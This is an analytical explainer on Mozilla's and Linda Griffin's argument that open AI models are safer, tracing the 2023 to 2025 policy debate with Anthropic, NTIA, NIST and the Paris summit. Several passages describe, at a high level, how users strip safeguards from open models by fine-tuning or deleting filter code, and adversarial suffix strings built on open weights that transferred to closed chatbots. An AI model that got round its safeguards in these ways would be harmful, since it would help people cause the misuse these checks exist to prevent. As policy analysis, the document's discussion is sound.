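# Linda Griffin and Mozilla's argument that openness makes AI safer

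## The argument as Mozilla first made it in 2023

Linda Griffin leads global public policy at Mozilla, the non-profit-owned maker of the Firefox web browser. Mozilla argues that artificial intelligence (AI) becomes safer when its makers publish models, code and data, because outsiders can then inspect the systems, repeat results and do safety research. Opponents reply that publication also gives the systems to people who want to do harm, and that nobody can take back a published model. The dispute mattered in 2023 because lawmakers in Brussels and Washington were working on AI rules that could favour published models, burden them or in effect forbid them.

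Griffin is Mozilla's vice president for global policy, according to SXSW London's speaker profile, *Linda Griffin*. Her work covers all of Mozilla's organisations and ranges from the accountability of online platforms to AI, according to Tech Policy Press' profile, also titled *Linda Griffin*. Before joining Mozilla, she built the policy team at King, a mobile games developer, and ran policy and communications at the health start-up Kry. Earlier, she led Facebook's policy communications in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

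*AI Insight Forum*, a 2023 written submission to US senators by Mozilla Foundation president Mark Surman, describes Mozilla as both a non-profit foundation and a technology company. The foundation makes grants and runs campaigns, the company builds Firefox and other products, and a newer body, Mozilla.ai, does AI research and development. Griffin has made few statements on AI in her own name, and the early argument comes mainly from Mozilla's institutional texts, which are unsigned or carry colleagues' names. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a February 2024 progress report by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, lists her in its credits, and she made the case in her own name around the Paris AI summit a year later.

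### Weights, open models and closed models

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the model does its tasks well. This is expensive, but using the trained model is cheap. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running a 750-word prompt through it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore run the model, or alter it by further training (known as fine-tuning), without paying for the original training.

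A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and the public can use it only through the owner's service. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were examples in 2023. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Open-source AI is a stricter category that requires that anyone may use, study, change and share it, though people dispute how much of the training data this requires. Llama 2 was open-weight but not open source in this stricter sense. Meta called it open source, but the licence did not cover commercial developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's output to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, called the label misleading.

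Much of the 2023 debate ignored the distinction. Seger and colleagues call a model "open-source" if the public can get its architecture and weights for free, reasoning that licence terms will not restrain someone planning serious harm. Mozilla's term, "openness", is broader and covers data, code, documentation and safety tools as well as weights.

### Scrutiny as a reason for openness

EU legislators were finishing the AI Act in the summer of 2023, and both the European Parliament and the member states had proposed language on open source. Mozilla contributed a blog post, *Openness and AI* (2023), dated 9 August. The foundation had released a version by 1 August, the date of Open Future's short summary, *Mozilla position on Openness & AI in the AI Act* (2023). The post went up from Surman's account, and Mozilla's author page, *Maximilian Gahntz*, lists it among the articles by Gahntz, the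 foundation's AI policy lead.

The safety argument takes up little of the post. Mozilla wrote that permissive licences give researchers access to models and their components so they can evaluate their safety and trustworthiness. In support, it cited a coalition paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, in which open-source groups argued that direct access to components helps research on bias, safety and security. A company that can download a model's weights can also run its own tests before building a product on the model, and can check the training data if that is public. This makes some of the work of complying with the law easier for such companies. Mozilla concluded that duties on open-source projects should be proportionate, with protections against anyone using the open-source label to avoid regulation.

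Although it favoured openness, Mozilla warned that companies could exploit vague definitions of "open" to escape oversight, and asked that the law name the components a developer must publish to qualify for an exemption. It also conceded that people can adapt a released model for any purpose unless the licence forbids it, and said legislators should take this into account. It said only that the "potential for abuse inherent in powerful models" made already difficult questions harder.

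Mozilla made the argument more boldly in its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It published the statement on 31 October 2023, the day after the White House issued an executive order on AI and the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The short statement has 1,821 signatures, according to Mozilla's page, including those of Surman, the security specialist Bruce Schneier, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan.

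The signatories began their defence of open models by conceding that malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a commentary sympathetic to open models, supports the second concern. It says that Meta's guidance for Llama 2 left much of the work of preventing harm to the developers who built on it, and that even well-intentioned developers might struggle. The signatories replied that proprietary technologies have the same problems, and that experience shows "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Their argument depends mostly on the claim about experience, but they gave no example to support it.

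They named three aims for investment in openness:

- faster understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms, through independent research and shared knowledge;
- more public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems;
- lower barriers for new companies that want to build AI responsibly.

The third aim is more about the market than about inspection. It relates to a warning elsewhere in the text that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation.

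The signatories also wrote that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. The 1,821 signatures are therefore evidence of agreement that openness would be critical to safety, but not of support for publishing the weights of the most capable models, which was the point in dispute.

In his submission of 8 November, Surman came closer to explaining how scrutiny would work. He argued that openly available models, code and data let independent researchers study a system and make it easier to trace a harm to whoever is best placed to fix it. He added that open models also make closed ones easier to audit, because researchers can develop a test on an open model and then try it on a closed one that they can reach only through a company's service.

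### The case against releasing the most capable models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the opposing case to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, three months before the statement. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said the danger he most wanted senators to consider was the misuse of biology. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the steps in causing biological harm that can't be learned from Google or textbooks. The models of the day filled in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from the pace of progress and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years without protections in place. He only outlined the findings and offered senators a private briefing, so outside researchers could not repeat or check the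 work from his testimony.

Amodei argued that protecting Anthropic's own model would not be enough, because bad actors could build a model from scratch, steal one, or repurpose an open one if a powerful enough one became available. He wanted the law to require new models to pass a battery of safety tests before release, and public money to fund the science of testing, which he considered immature.

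*Transcript* (Justin Hendrix, 2023) records the strongest objection to Mozilla's argument, which Amodei raised during questioning. He said that a company running its own model can respond to abuse by altering the model, cutting off a user or narrowing what the model will do, but can do none of these things after an uncontrolled release. He accepted small and medium-sized open models and called the risks from those already released "relatively limited", but he was concerned about the path towards larger ones. He said there might be ways to release a model so that its guardrails were harder to get around, and he wanted senators to challenge advocates of open release to solve that problem.

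The two other witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agreed. Bengio, who had championed open source throughout his career, passed on a colleague's question: if nuclear bombs were software, would anyone allow open-source bombs? Russell asked who would be liable if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb. None of this was a call for a general ban. In a position Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models as a category, and that it wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

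Seger and colleagues made the case most fully in September 2023, a month before the Joint Statement. They accepted that open publication had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI, and they thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the worst dangers. But they argued that some highly capable models were likely to appear soon whose release might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. By extreme risks they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for example through new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.

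Much of the argument rests on users' ability to remove safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that check what goes in and out of the model, and users can avoid them by running the weights with different code. Deleting a single line of code was enough to remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. In other cases, the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and a user can train it to stop refusing. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the data its customers use, but it can't see what people do with the model on their own machines. So a safety test before release covers only the model as the developer built it, and other people may change it afterward.

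Release is also irreversible. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. An ordinary software patch usually benefits the person who installs it, but Seger and colleagues point out that safety fixes for AI models often remove abilities, so a person who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues also examined outside evaluation, the benefit that Mozilla cared about most. They agreed that outside evaluators catch things developers miss, and that some research requires deep access to a model. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, needs nearly full access. But much safety testing requires only asking a model questions. Interpretability methods did not yet work on the largest models, and academics sometimes lacked the computers to run them. Seger and colleagues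 therefore preferred less risky routes to the same end, such as release in stages, downloads for vetted researchers and rewards for members of the public who report safety failures. OpenAI's trial of such rewards drew more than 1,500 submissions, though they seemed to add little to what its internal testers already knew.

Seger and colleagues admit that these routes have a weakness, because a developer that chooses its own auditors can choose friendly ones. They wanted common standards and mandatory audits to prevent this. Mozilla's argument is strongest on this point, because publishing the weights is a simpler way to stop the developer from deciding who examines the model.

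Both sides cited the same experiment. Researchers had used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey a harmful request when added to it. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Surman cited this as evidence that open models help people audit closed ones, while Seger and colleagues cited it to show that releasing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others. Both readings are correct, but whether the discovery made anyone safer depends on how quickly companies could repair the fault. Surman did not discuss this, and Seger and colleagues doubted that companies could repair AI models quickly or completely.

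### What the Joint Statement answers

The signatories did answer part of this argument. They conceded that open models can be misused, but replied that closed models can be too. They also identified a real drawback of strict control, which is that it concentrates power. Seger and colleagues took this concern seriously enough to devote part of their paper to other ways of spreading control over AI.

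The signatories did not address irreversibility, although Amodei had raised it in July. His point was about what a company can do once abuse has started, so the fact that people also abuse closed models does not answer it. Mozilla made the comparison stronger when it reported on Surman's appearance before the senators. It wrote that open-source AI faced a threat from "speculative fears" of misuse and that proprietary technologies are "equally susceptible to abuse". It gave no evidence that the susceptibility is equal, and there is reason to doubt it if users can strip the safeguards from open models but not from closed ones. The signatories did not discuss that difference either, or say whether any capability would make a model too dangerous to publish.

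They also opposed a position that neither Amodei nor Seger and colleagues held. Both accepted many open models and objected only to some future ones. Surman's submission moved some way towards their view. He wrote that every project, open source or otherwise, should meet "minimum criteria of responsible release", but that restrictive licensing would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. He did not say what the criteria would be or whether a model could fail them.

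### Open source at Bletchley Park

The summit on 1 and 2 November settled nothing about open source. The scientists' roundtable recommended discussing open and closed release "but not too heatedly". The UK government's official record of the first day, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), gives both sides of the argument in its account of the roundtable on unpredictable advances: open models help transparency and research, but it is "impossible to withdraw" one with dangerous capabilities. The group's chair, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had benefited greatly from open-source software as a young computer scientist and now wondered whether the practice could continue with large AI models. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, instead called for AI to be available to the public on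 open-source terms.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall found "no real consensus" at the sessions she attended, according to a Politico newsletter reproduced by OpenUK (2023), a British open-source organisation. Hall compared the arguments for open source to letting anyone have a gun, but added that a ban would give all the power to the big companies.

Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, was more favourable. He told Politico that he saw tiny start-ups grow into billion-dollar companies within months by building on open source, and that there was "a very high bar" to restricting it in any way. This supported Mozilla's side, but his stated reason was economic, and he did not claim in the remarks Politico printed that open models were safer. The UK government summary of the session he chaired on the second day does not mention open source.

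Mozilla's president, Surman, also made an economic case. In *A Third Way on AI*, an essay published on 7 November, Surman and François rejected the choice between unbridled optimism and existential fear. They presented open source as a way to spur competition, since smaller AI companies need access to the technology's building blocks, much as Firefox had depended on open-source technology to compete in the early days of the web.

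## The case put to US regulators in 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the US Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, organised a letter to the department, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), which nearly 50 organisations and academics signed. Mozilla (2024) filed its own comments two days later, on 27 March, and in September it commented on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

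These texts explain far better than the Joint Statement how openness is supposed to produce safety, and they are more guarded. The signatories of the joint letter wrote that they did not claim openness was always beneficial, and that it may sometimes worsen the risks of AI. Surman and colleagues had already conceded, in the February progress report whose credits include Griffin, that openness alone would not make models trustworthy.

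### Three routes from openness to safety

The first route is scrutiny by people the developer did not choose. They can obtain the weights, run the model without the developer's filters, study its internal activity and retrain it to see how easily it stops refusing requests. The signatories of the joint letter cited research by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued that auditors with this kind of access can mount stronger attacks and interpret a model more thoroughly. Finding a fault helps only if somebody acts on it. NTIA's report on the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), described how the developer could correct its next model, other developers could avoid the same weakness, and the public could hold companies responsible for the models they choose to build on.

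Surman and colleagues themselves describe a case that shows how this can fail. Mistral released an open model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, and researchers quickly warned that it would give users instructions for bomb-making and self-harm. Mistral's founder answered that the developers who build applications were responsible for safety, not the company that makes the model. Outsiders found the fault, but Mistral did not accept responsibility for fixing it. To find it, they only needed to type prompts, which users of a closed model can also do.

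The second route is reproducibility. Suppose a researcher reports that a hosted model gave dangerous advice in eight of 100 trials, and a month later a colleague counts only two. The first researcher may have made a mistake, or the company may have changed the model, and neither researcher can tell which. If both have the same weights, they can rule out a change to the model. A company can also withdraw a hosted model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observed that the regular retirement of closed models had already undermined reproducible research.

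In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together over 40 researchers and practitioners to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. The meeting led to a paper that May, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, in which Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) noted that spacing, punctuation and capital letters in a prompt can have an important effect on a model's performance. Even with fixed weights, a tester therefore has to publish the exact prompts and the evaluation code as well as a score, so that someone else with the same weights can repeat the test.

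The third route is a broader research base. Most universities and non-profits cannot afford to train a large model, but they can download one and work on its safety. NTIA gave the example of Llama 2, which outsiders used to study a technique OpenAI had introduced for shaping a model's behaviour with human feedback. Someone who adapts an open model for a narrow purpose can also design safeguards for that purpose. The maker of an online therapy chatbot, for instance, can filter out harmful mental-health content that the developer of a general-purpose model might never have considered. Mozilla told NIST that research with open models had advanced adversarial testing and the measurement of bias.

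Developers who download a model still face computing costs, however. NTIA reported that Meta expected to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. It also warned that a wider group of developers would include some who ignore safety practices. All three routes depend on what people do with the access they get. Kapoor and colleagues made the same point about transparency, writing that open weights make outside evaluation possible but do not guarantee it.

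### The comparison with open-source software

Much of Mozilla's confidence came from its experience with software. In its comments to NIST, Mozilla referred to a "strong evidentiary basis" for the view that open source makes software safer, and argued that AI models share many properties with ordinary programs, especially when people download and run them on their own machines. The signatories of the joint letter cited an analysis of 1,067 commercial codebases, 96% of which contained open-source software, and an estimate that such software is worth more than $8 trillion. These figures show that open source is useful and nearly universal, but not that it is safer than closed software, let alone that openness would make AI models safer.

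The comparison is weakest when a fault has to be found and fixed. A programmer can read source code, find the line that fails to check an input, correct it and check that the error is gone. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can point to a line that contains a dangerous ability. Basdevant and colleagues, several of whom worked for Mozilla, wrote that source code can help explain and reproduce what a program does, but that an AI system's behaviour also depends on things like its training data, which may not be visible in the finished product. If some of that data was fraudulent, they saw no simple way to remove it from the model without retraining the whole system, though they mentioned early attempts to let outside contributors patch weights as programmers patch code.

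Repairs also have to reach users, and the comparison fails here because, as Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023, people who want a model's dangerous abilities will not install a version without them. A developer cannot rely on a distributor to withdraw the old version either. NTIA pointed out that Mistral had released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to one another.

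So experience with software supports the claim that more people will find more faults, though they find a model's faults mostly by experimenting with it, not by reading it. It gives much less support to the claim that the faults will then be repaired. Withers (2024) took a similar middle position in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote that open-weight models bring some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways.

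### Weights without training data

With a model's weights, other people can repeat a test of the model, but not the training run that produced it. To repeat the training, they would need the training data, the code that cleaned and filtered it, the training code with its settings, and a great deal of computing power. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for the whole Llama 2 series would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

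A few developers have published nearly everything. Basdevant and colleagues describe how EleutherAI released its 16 Pythia models with 154 saved stages of training for each and tools to reconstruct how the training data was fed in. Researchers can use these to study how a behaviour develops during training, which the finished weights do not show. But Kapoor and colleagues found that open models do not usually come with this much material.

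Ordinary tests are also harder to interpret without access to the training data. If the test questions were in that data, a good score may show only that the model memorised the answers. Nor can anyone tell whether a model amplifies the biases in its data, or merely repeats them, without examining that data.

This is why the definition of open-source AI matters to the safety argument. Mozilla suggested that NIST adopt a clear definition, such as the one the Open Source Initiative was drafting, and in October 2024 it again told US regulators that it supported the organisation's work (Mozilla, 2024). The resulting definition does not require developers to publish their training data. Sam Johnston criticised Mozilla in December 2024 for backing the definition.

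The dispute is over what counts as the "source" of a model. Basdevant and colleagues left open whether it is the dataset, from which the developer made the weights, or the weights themselves, which people usually alter when they want to change the model. Some of the data, such as health records, is confidential, which is a reason not to demand all of it. These are reasonable grounds for a looser definition, but they do not resolve Johnston's objection about reproducibility, because a model can qualify as open source even if nobody outside the company can repeat its training or check what went into it.

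### Marginal risk

Mozilla's main answer to the objection about misuse was that regulators should consider the marginal risk of open models. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, defined this for NTIA as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. An open model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk if a closed model or a web search is just as helpful. The signatories of the joint letter asked the government to base policy on clear evidence of marginal risk, and Mozilla asked NIST to define misuse risk as marginal risk.

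The method came from Kapoor and colleagues. Their 25 authors included employees of Mozilla.ai, Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology, so the paper was not independent of the campaign for openness. It sets out six steps for assessing any particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
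3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of the analyses incomplete. For example, the study on biological weapons had shown that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information was also on the internet. Two newer studies had found that language models did not significantly increase access to such information.

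They then worked through two cases in full. In the first, attackers use AI to find weaknesses in software. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the weaknesses first. This conclusion depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

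The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, for which the evidence was much stronger. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but they could now fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person and share that model with people who had no technical skill. Developers of closed models can enforce guardrails against this, but users of open models can easily get around them. Many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, so it was no longer feasible to keep them out of circulation. Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk considerable and found it hard to identify plausible defences, although they thought authorities could act against models tailored for the purpose.

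Mozilla's summary of this research was more favourable than the research itself. It said the paper emphasised limited evidence that open models create new risks. That fairly describes several of the cases but omits the one in which Kapoor and colleagues found clear harm. They also wrote that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, but did not by itself demonstrate an increased risk. Lack of evidence for a risk is different from evidence that the risk is small, and much of the disagreement is about who should have to produce the evidence before an irreversible release.

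Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a new open model would bring the annual number of cases of one type of fraud to 160, whether or not older open models existed.

| What fraudsters can use | Successful frauds a year |
|---|---:|
| Existing technology only | 100 |
| Existing technology and closed models | 120 |
| The same, plus earlier open models | 150 |
| The same, plus the new open model | 160 |

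The new model adds 60 frauds compared with existing technology alone, and 40 compared with existing technology and closed models. It adds only 10 if the baseline also includes the open models already in circulation.

The last figure is the right one for a government deciding whether to block this release, because blocking it would not remove the older models, but it is a poor guide to the effects of open release as a general policy. If five successive models each add ten frauds, the total rises by 50, though each assessment would show an increase of only ten. NTIA included already released models in its baseline because blocking a new one would not remove them, but warned that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

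Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot deal with dangers nobody has yet imagined.

### Misuse guidance and "gradients of access"

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published draft guidance on managing misuse of the most capable models. The draft set developers seven objectives: to anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage it before deployment, respond to misuse afterwards and be transparent about all of this.

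Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* summarised its objections in September. The main objection was that NIST had assumed one organisation builds the model, runs it and monitors its users. In the full comments, Mozilla called three of the objectives "fundamentally misaligned" with open-source AI. Theft matters little when the developer gives the weights away. Somebody with no connection to the developer usually deploys the model. The developer also cannot monitor a copy on another person's computer, and collecting data there would probably violate that person's privacy.

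Mozilla wanted NIST to divide responsibilities among developers, people who modify models and people who deploy them, and to set lighter requirements for smaller projects. It admitted that tiering requirements this way might add risk. It also suggested public databases of misuse incidents and shared tools for detecting abuse.

Mozilla described open development accurately, but its description also supports the other side's argument. If nobody can monitor or stop the use of a downloaded model, it makes no sense to ask its developer to do so, but this is also why Amodei and others worried about releasing the most capable models. The incident databases Mozilla suggested would help people learn from abuse but would not stop the person responsible. Mozilla also suggested defining misuse as a violation of the model's licence or terms of service. This would have made the problem worse, because under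 a very permissive licence somebody could cause serious harm with a model without "misusing" it.

Mozilla's most useful proposal was for NIST to list the stages of increasing access to a model, which it called "gradients of access". These would run from using the model in a chat window, to training it further, to seeing its weights and finally downloading them. NIST would state the risks at each stage instead of sorting models into open and closed. Mozilla drew on earlier work by the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman, who had described six levels of release from fully closed to fully open.

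A gradient of access lets developers match access to purpose. Seger and colleagues had recommended staged releases and vetted downloads with the same aim, so the two sides were now closer than their exchanges in 2023 suggested. But the last step on the gradient differs from the others because a company can't withdraw a public download as it can a chat service or a researcher's account. Mozilla left it to NIST to describe the risks of each step and did not say what evidence should prevent a developer from taking the last one.

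Basdevant and colleagues distinguish models from the systems built around them. They argued that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, and a chatbot based on an open model can have its own content filters. This is a good reason to test complete products and to regulate uses. It is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, since a person who downloads the weights can build a system with no filters.

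### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights at that time, because the evidence did not show that restrictions were justified, though it did not rule out a future need for them either. NTIA accepted much of Mozilla's case for scrutiny, finding that access to weights was necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for exhaustive testing. It also accepted that users can remove safeguards from open models more easily than from closed ones.

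The agency recommended a cycle of monitoring in which the government would collect evidence, through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits, and compare it with thresholds set for particular risks. If a threshold was crossed, the government could restrict access to certain models or take other measures. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the agency's use of marginal risk and its decision against immediate restrictions, and called for more public support for open-source AI.

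NTIA recognized the main difficulty with its plan, which was that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence of a serious danger might arrive only after release. It proposed auditing the leading closed models as an early warning, since it expected open models to match their abilities within months or years. This would work only if the government tested the closed models quickly enough and acted before an open equivalent appeared. NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

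## Griffin's case at the Paris summit and the change of emphasis in 2025

After NTIA advised against immediate restrictions on open models, Mozilla worked on the more practical problem of helping people build safe products on them. On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University hosted the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco. More than 45 researchers and practitioners took part, including staff from Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. The French government co-sponsored the event as part of its preparations for the AI Action Summit in Paris the following February.

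The organisers explained their approach in an announcement. François, Bdeir and Péran (2024), in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*, wrote that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model inside it. They divided the work into five areas:

- definitions of harm, and what governments and large companies leave out of theirs;
- safety tools for developers who use open models;
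- content safety classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful material going into or coming out of a model;
- the risks of AI agents, which act for a user by booking travel or changing code, for example;
- ways for the public, especially neglected communities, to help shape safety systems.

Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) summarises the discussions. Developers found it hard to choose a classifier because they had no open, standard way to compare how well classifiers handle different languages and kinds of content, so each had to run its own slow tests. Agents posed a harder problem because content filters check text and images, but an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. Participants worked through the example of an agent that chooses a babysitter. They wanted shared tests, open datasets and a "cookbook" showing developers of any skill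 level how to set up a classifier.

The signatories of the 2023 Joint Statement had claimed that access makes technology safer. The participants in San Francisco described what developers with access still lacked, including money, expertise and consistent benchmarks. Their discussion was more useful, but they did not answer the objection about misuse, because someone who downloads a model to do harm can run it without the classifier.

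### ROOST

One result of this work was Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that launched at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. In Mozilla's *ROOST* (2025), Surman wrote that Mozilla had given a small seed grant to the Columbia research that became ROOST, and that the San Francisco meeting had helped shape some of its priorities. Mozilla says Surman sits on ROOST's board.

ROOST began with child safety. It planned to offer free, open-source tools to detect, review and report child sexual abuse material, and had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, according to ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). Such tools were clearly needed. At a workshop that Mozilla and its partners held in Paris in December 2024, participants reported that some researchers and start-ups had trouble getting the data they needed to recognise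 known abuse material and remove it from training data.

Publishing a safety tool carries different risks from publishing a powerful model. Offenders might study an open detector to learn how to evade it, but the detector does not give them a new way to produce the material. ROOST's founding partners include OpenAI and Google, which can fund open safety tools while keeping their leading models closed. Mozilla's term "openness" covers both tools and weights, but ROOST's success would be evidence only for open tools.

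### What Griffin said in Paris

The Paris summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Dozens of governments backed a declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, and for countries to avoid market concentration. Britain and the United States refused to sign. US vice-president JD Vance and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that regulation was holding AI back.

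Griffin stated her views most fully in interviews for Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. She considered the summit a great success in changing the conversation about open source. The magazine paraphrased her as saying that the two earlier summits had treated open source exclusively as a risk. This is too harsh on Bletchley, whose official record also mentions the benefits of open models for transparency and research.

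"Open for open's sake is bad," Griffin said. She called all AI "tricky and dangerous" but denied that this was particular to open source, and added that "even open source needs guardrails". Her first point resembles one made at the December workshop, which she attended. Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025) reports that one participant described openness as a tool for the benefit of society and not an end in itself. Many participants wanted to treat open models, data and tools separately, because each has its own benefits and risks. If openness is only a tool, it should sometimes be the wrong one, but Griffin gave no example in the remarks Computer Weekly printed.

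Griffin is right that open models are not the only dangerous ones, but that does not mean open and closed models are equally dangerous. As Amodei told senators in 2023, the owner of a closed model can respond to abuse in ways that the developer of an open one cannot. Griffin's argument would have been stronger if she had claimed that the marginal risk of current open models was small.

Participants in the December workshop came closer to that claim. They cited the leak of Meta's Llama weights as evidence that many of the harms people feared from openness had not happened. This is useful evidence about Llama, but it does not show that releasing a much more capable model would be as uneventful.

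The value of guardrails also depends on what kind they are, and Griffin did not say which kind she meant. A user can remove a software filter from a downloaded model. A law can require a bank to test its chatbot, and it works equally well whether the chatbot uses an open or a closed model, but it won't stop an anonymous criminal. Only a rule that applies before publication, such as a required safety test, can prevent the release of a model that is too dangerous.

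She did support regulation in general. "We should be very sceptical of claims against regulation," she told Computer Weekly, arguing that profits for a few very large companies do not mean growth for everyone else. Mozilla took the same position a month later, when it responded to the White House's request for comments on a national AI plan. It wrote that "well-designed regulation is needed" to reduce risk and make AI more trustworthy, as quoted in MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025). But in its own summary of the submission, Mozilla also urged policymakers to resist approaches that "restrict AI models overall" and to target particular harms instead. That preference is reasonable for most harms, but it is harder to defend for a harm that becomes possible as soon as a model's weights are public.

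### Public trust

Griffin also argued that closed models cannot win the public trust governments need in order to use AI in public services. She said people would not trust "proprietary, walled garden models where no one understands what's going into them".

A government has good reasons to prefer an open model. It can run the model on its own computers, keep the same version for as long as it likes and let outside experts test it. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a former Google engineer, told Computer Weekly that small models suit critical uses because people can audit them and trace their errors. But training data is most of what goes into a model, and most open-weight models are published without it. Griffin's argument is therefore a better case for open data and good documentation than for open weights alone.

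She offered no evidence that people trust a public service more when it uses an open model. Few citizens will ever examine the model, and most are more likely to judge the service by how it treats them and whether they trust the people who check it. Andrew Strait, then associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the public needed reassurance that AI is safe, effective and reliable, and said "you can't do that without regulation". Trust is also different from safety, since people can trust a dangerous system.

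### The argument from motive

Griffin said policymakers worried about open source because the market leaders had been "very good at briefing against it". Those companies sell proprietary systems, she said, so open source is not in their commercial interests. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise advised people to look at who argues against open source and what they stand to gain.

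A company's interests are a good reason to ask for its evidence, especially when it has published only an outline, as Anthropic had when Amodei testified in 2023. But those interests do not show that the company is wrong. Nobody can take back a model once it has been downloaded, whether or not the person saying so sells closed models. Yoshua Bengio, a longtime champion of open source, shared Amodei's concern.

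Companies also lobby for open models. Meta commissioned a report on the British economy from Public First. *Capability, control and growth* estimated that faster and wider adoption of open-source AI could add £40 billion to growth over the decade to 2035. According to the Open Source Initiative, the venture capital firm a16z asked the White House to signal support for open-source AI, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, asked for public computing resources for it. Employees of Meta, Mistral and a16z had signed the Joint Statement.

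Mozilla has commercial interests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Mozilla.ai was trying to balance its commitment to openness with the need to make a profit, and planned to launch its first commercial products in the autumn. In September 2026, Mozilla announced a partnership that makes a Mistral model one of the choices in Firefox's AI panel (Downes, 2026, *Mozilla and Mistral*). Mozilla also has an opposing interest, because Google is its largest source of revenue. Surman acknowledged this in Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age*, describing Google as both a partner and a competitor.

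ROOST's list of backers also makes Griffin's account look too simple. Google and OpenAI had reasons to support open safety tools even though they kept their best models closed. Companies on both sides of the dispute tend to publish what suits them.

### Open source and market concentration

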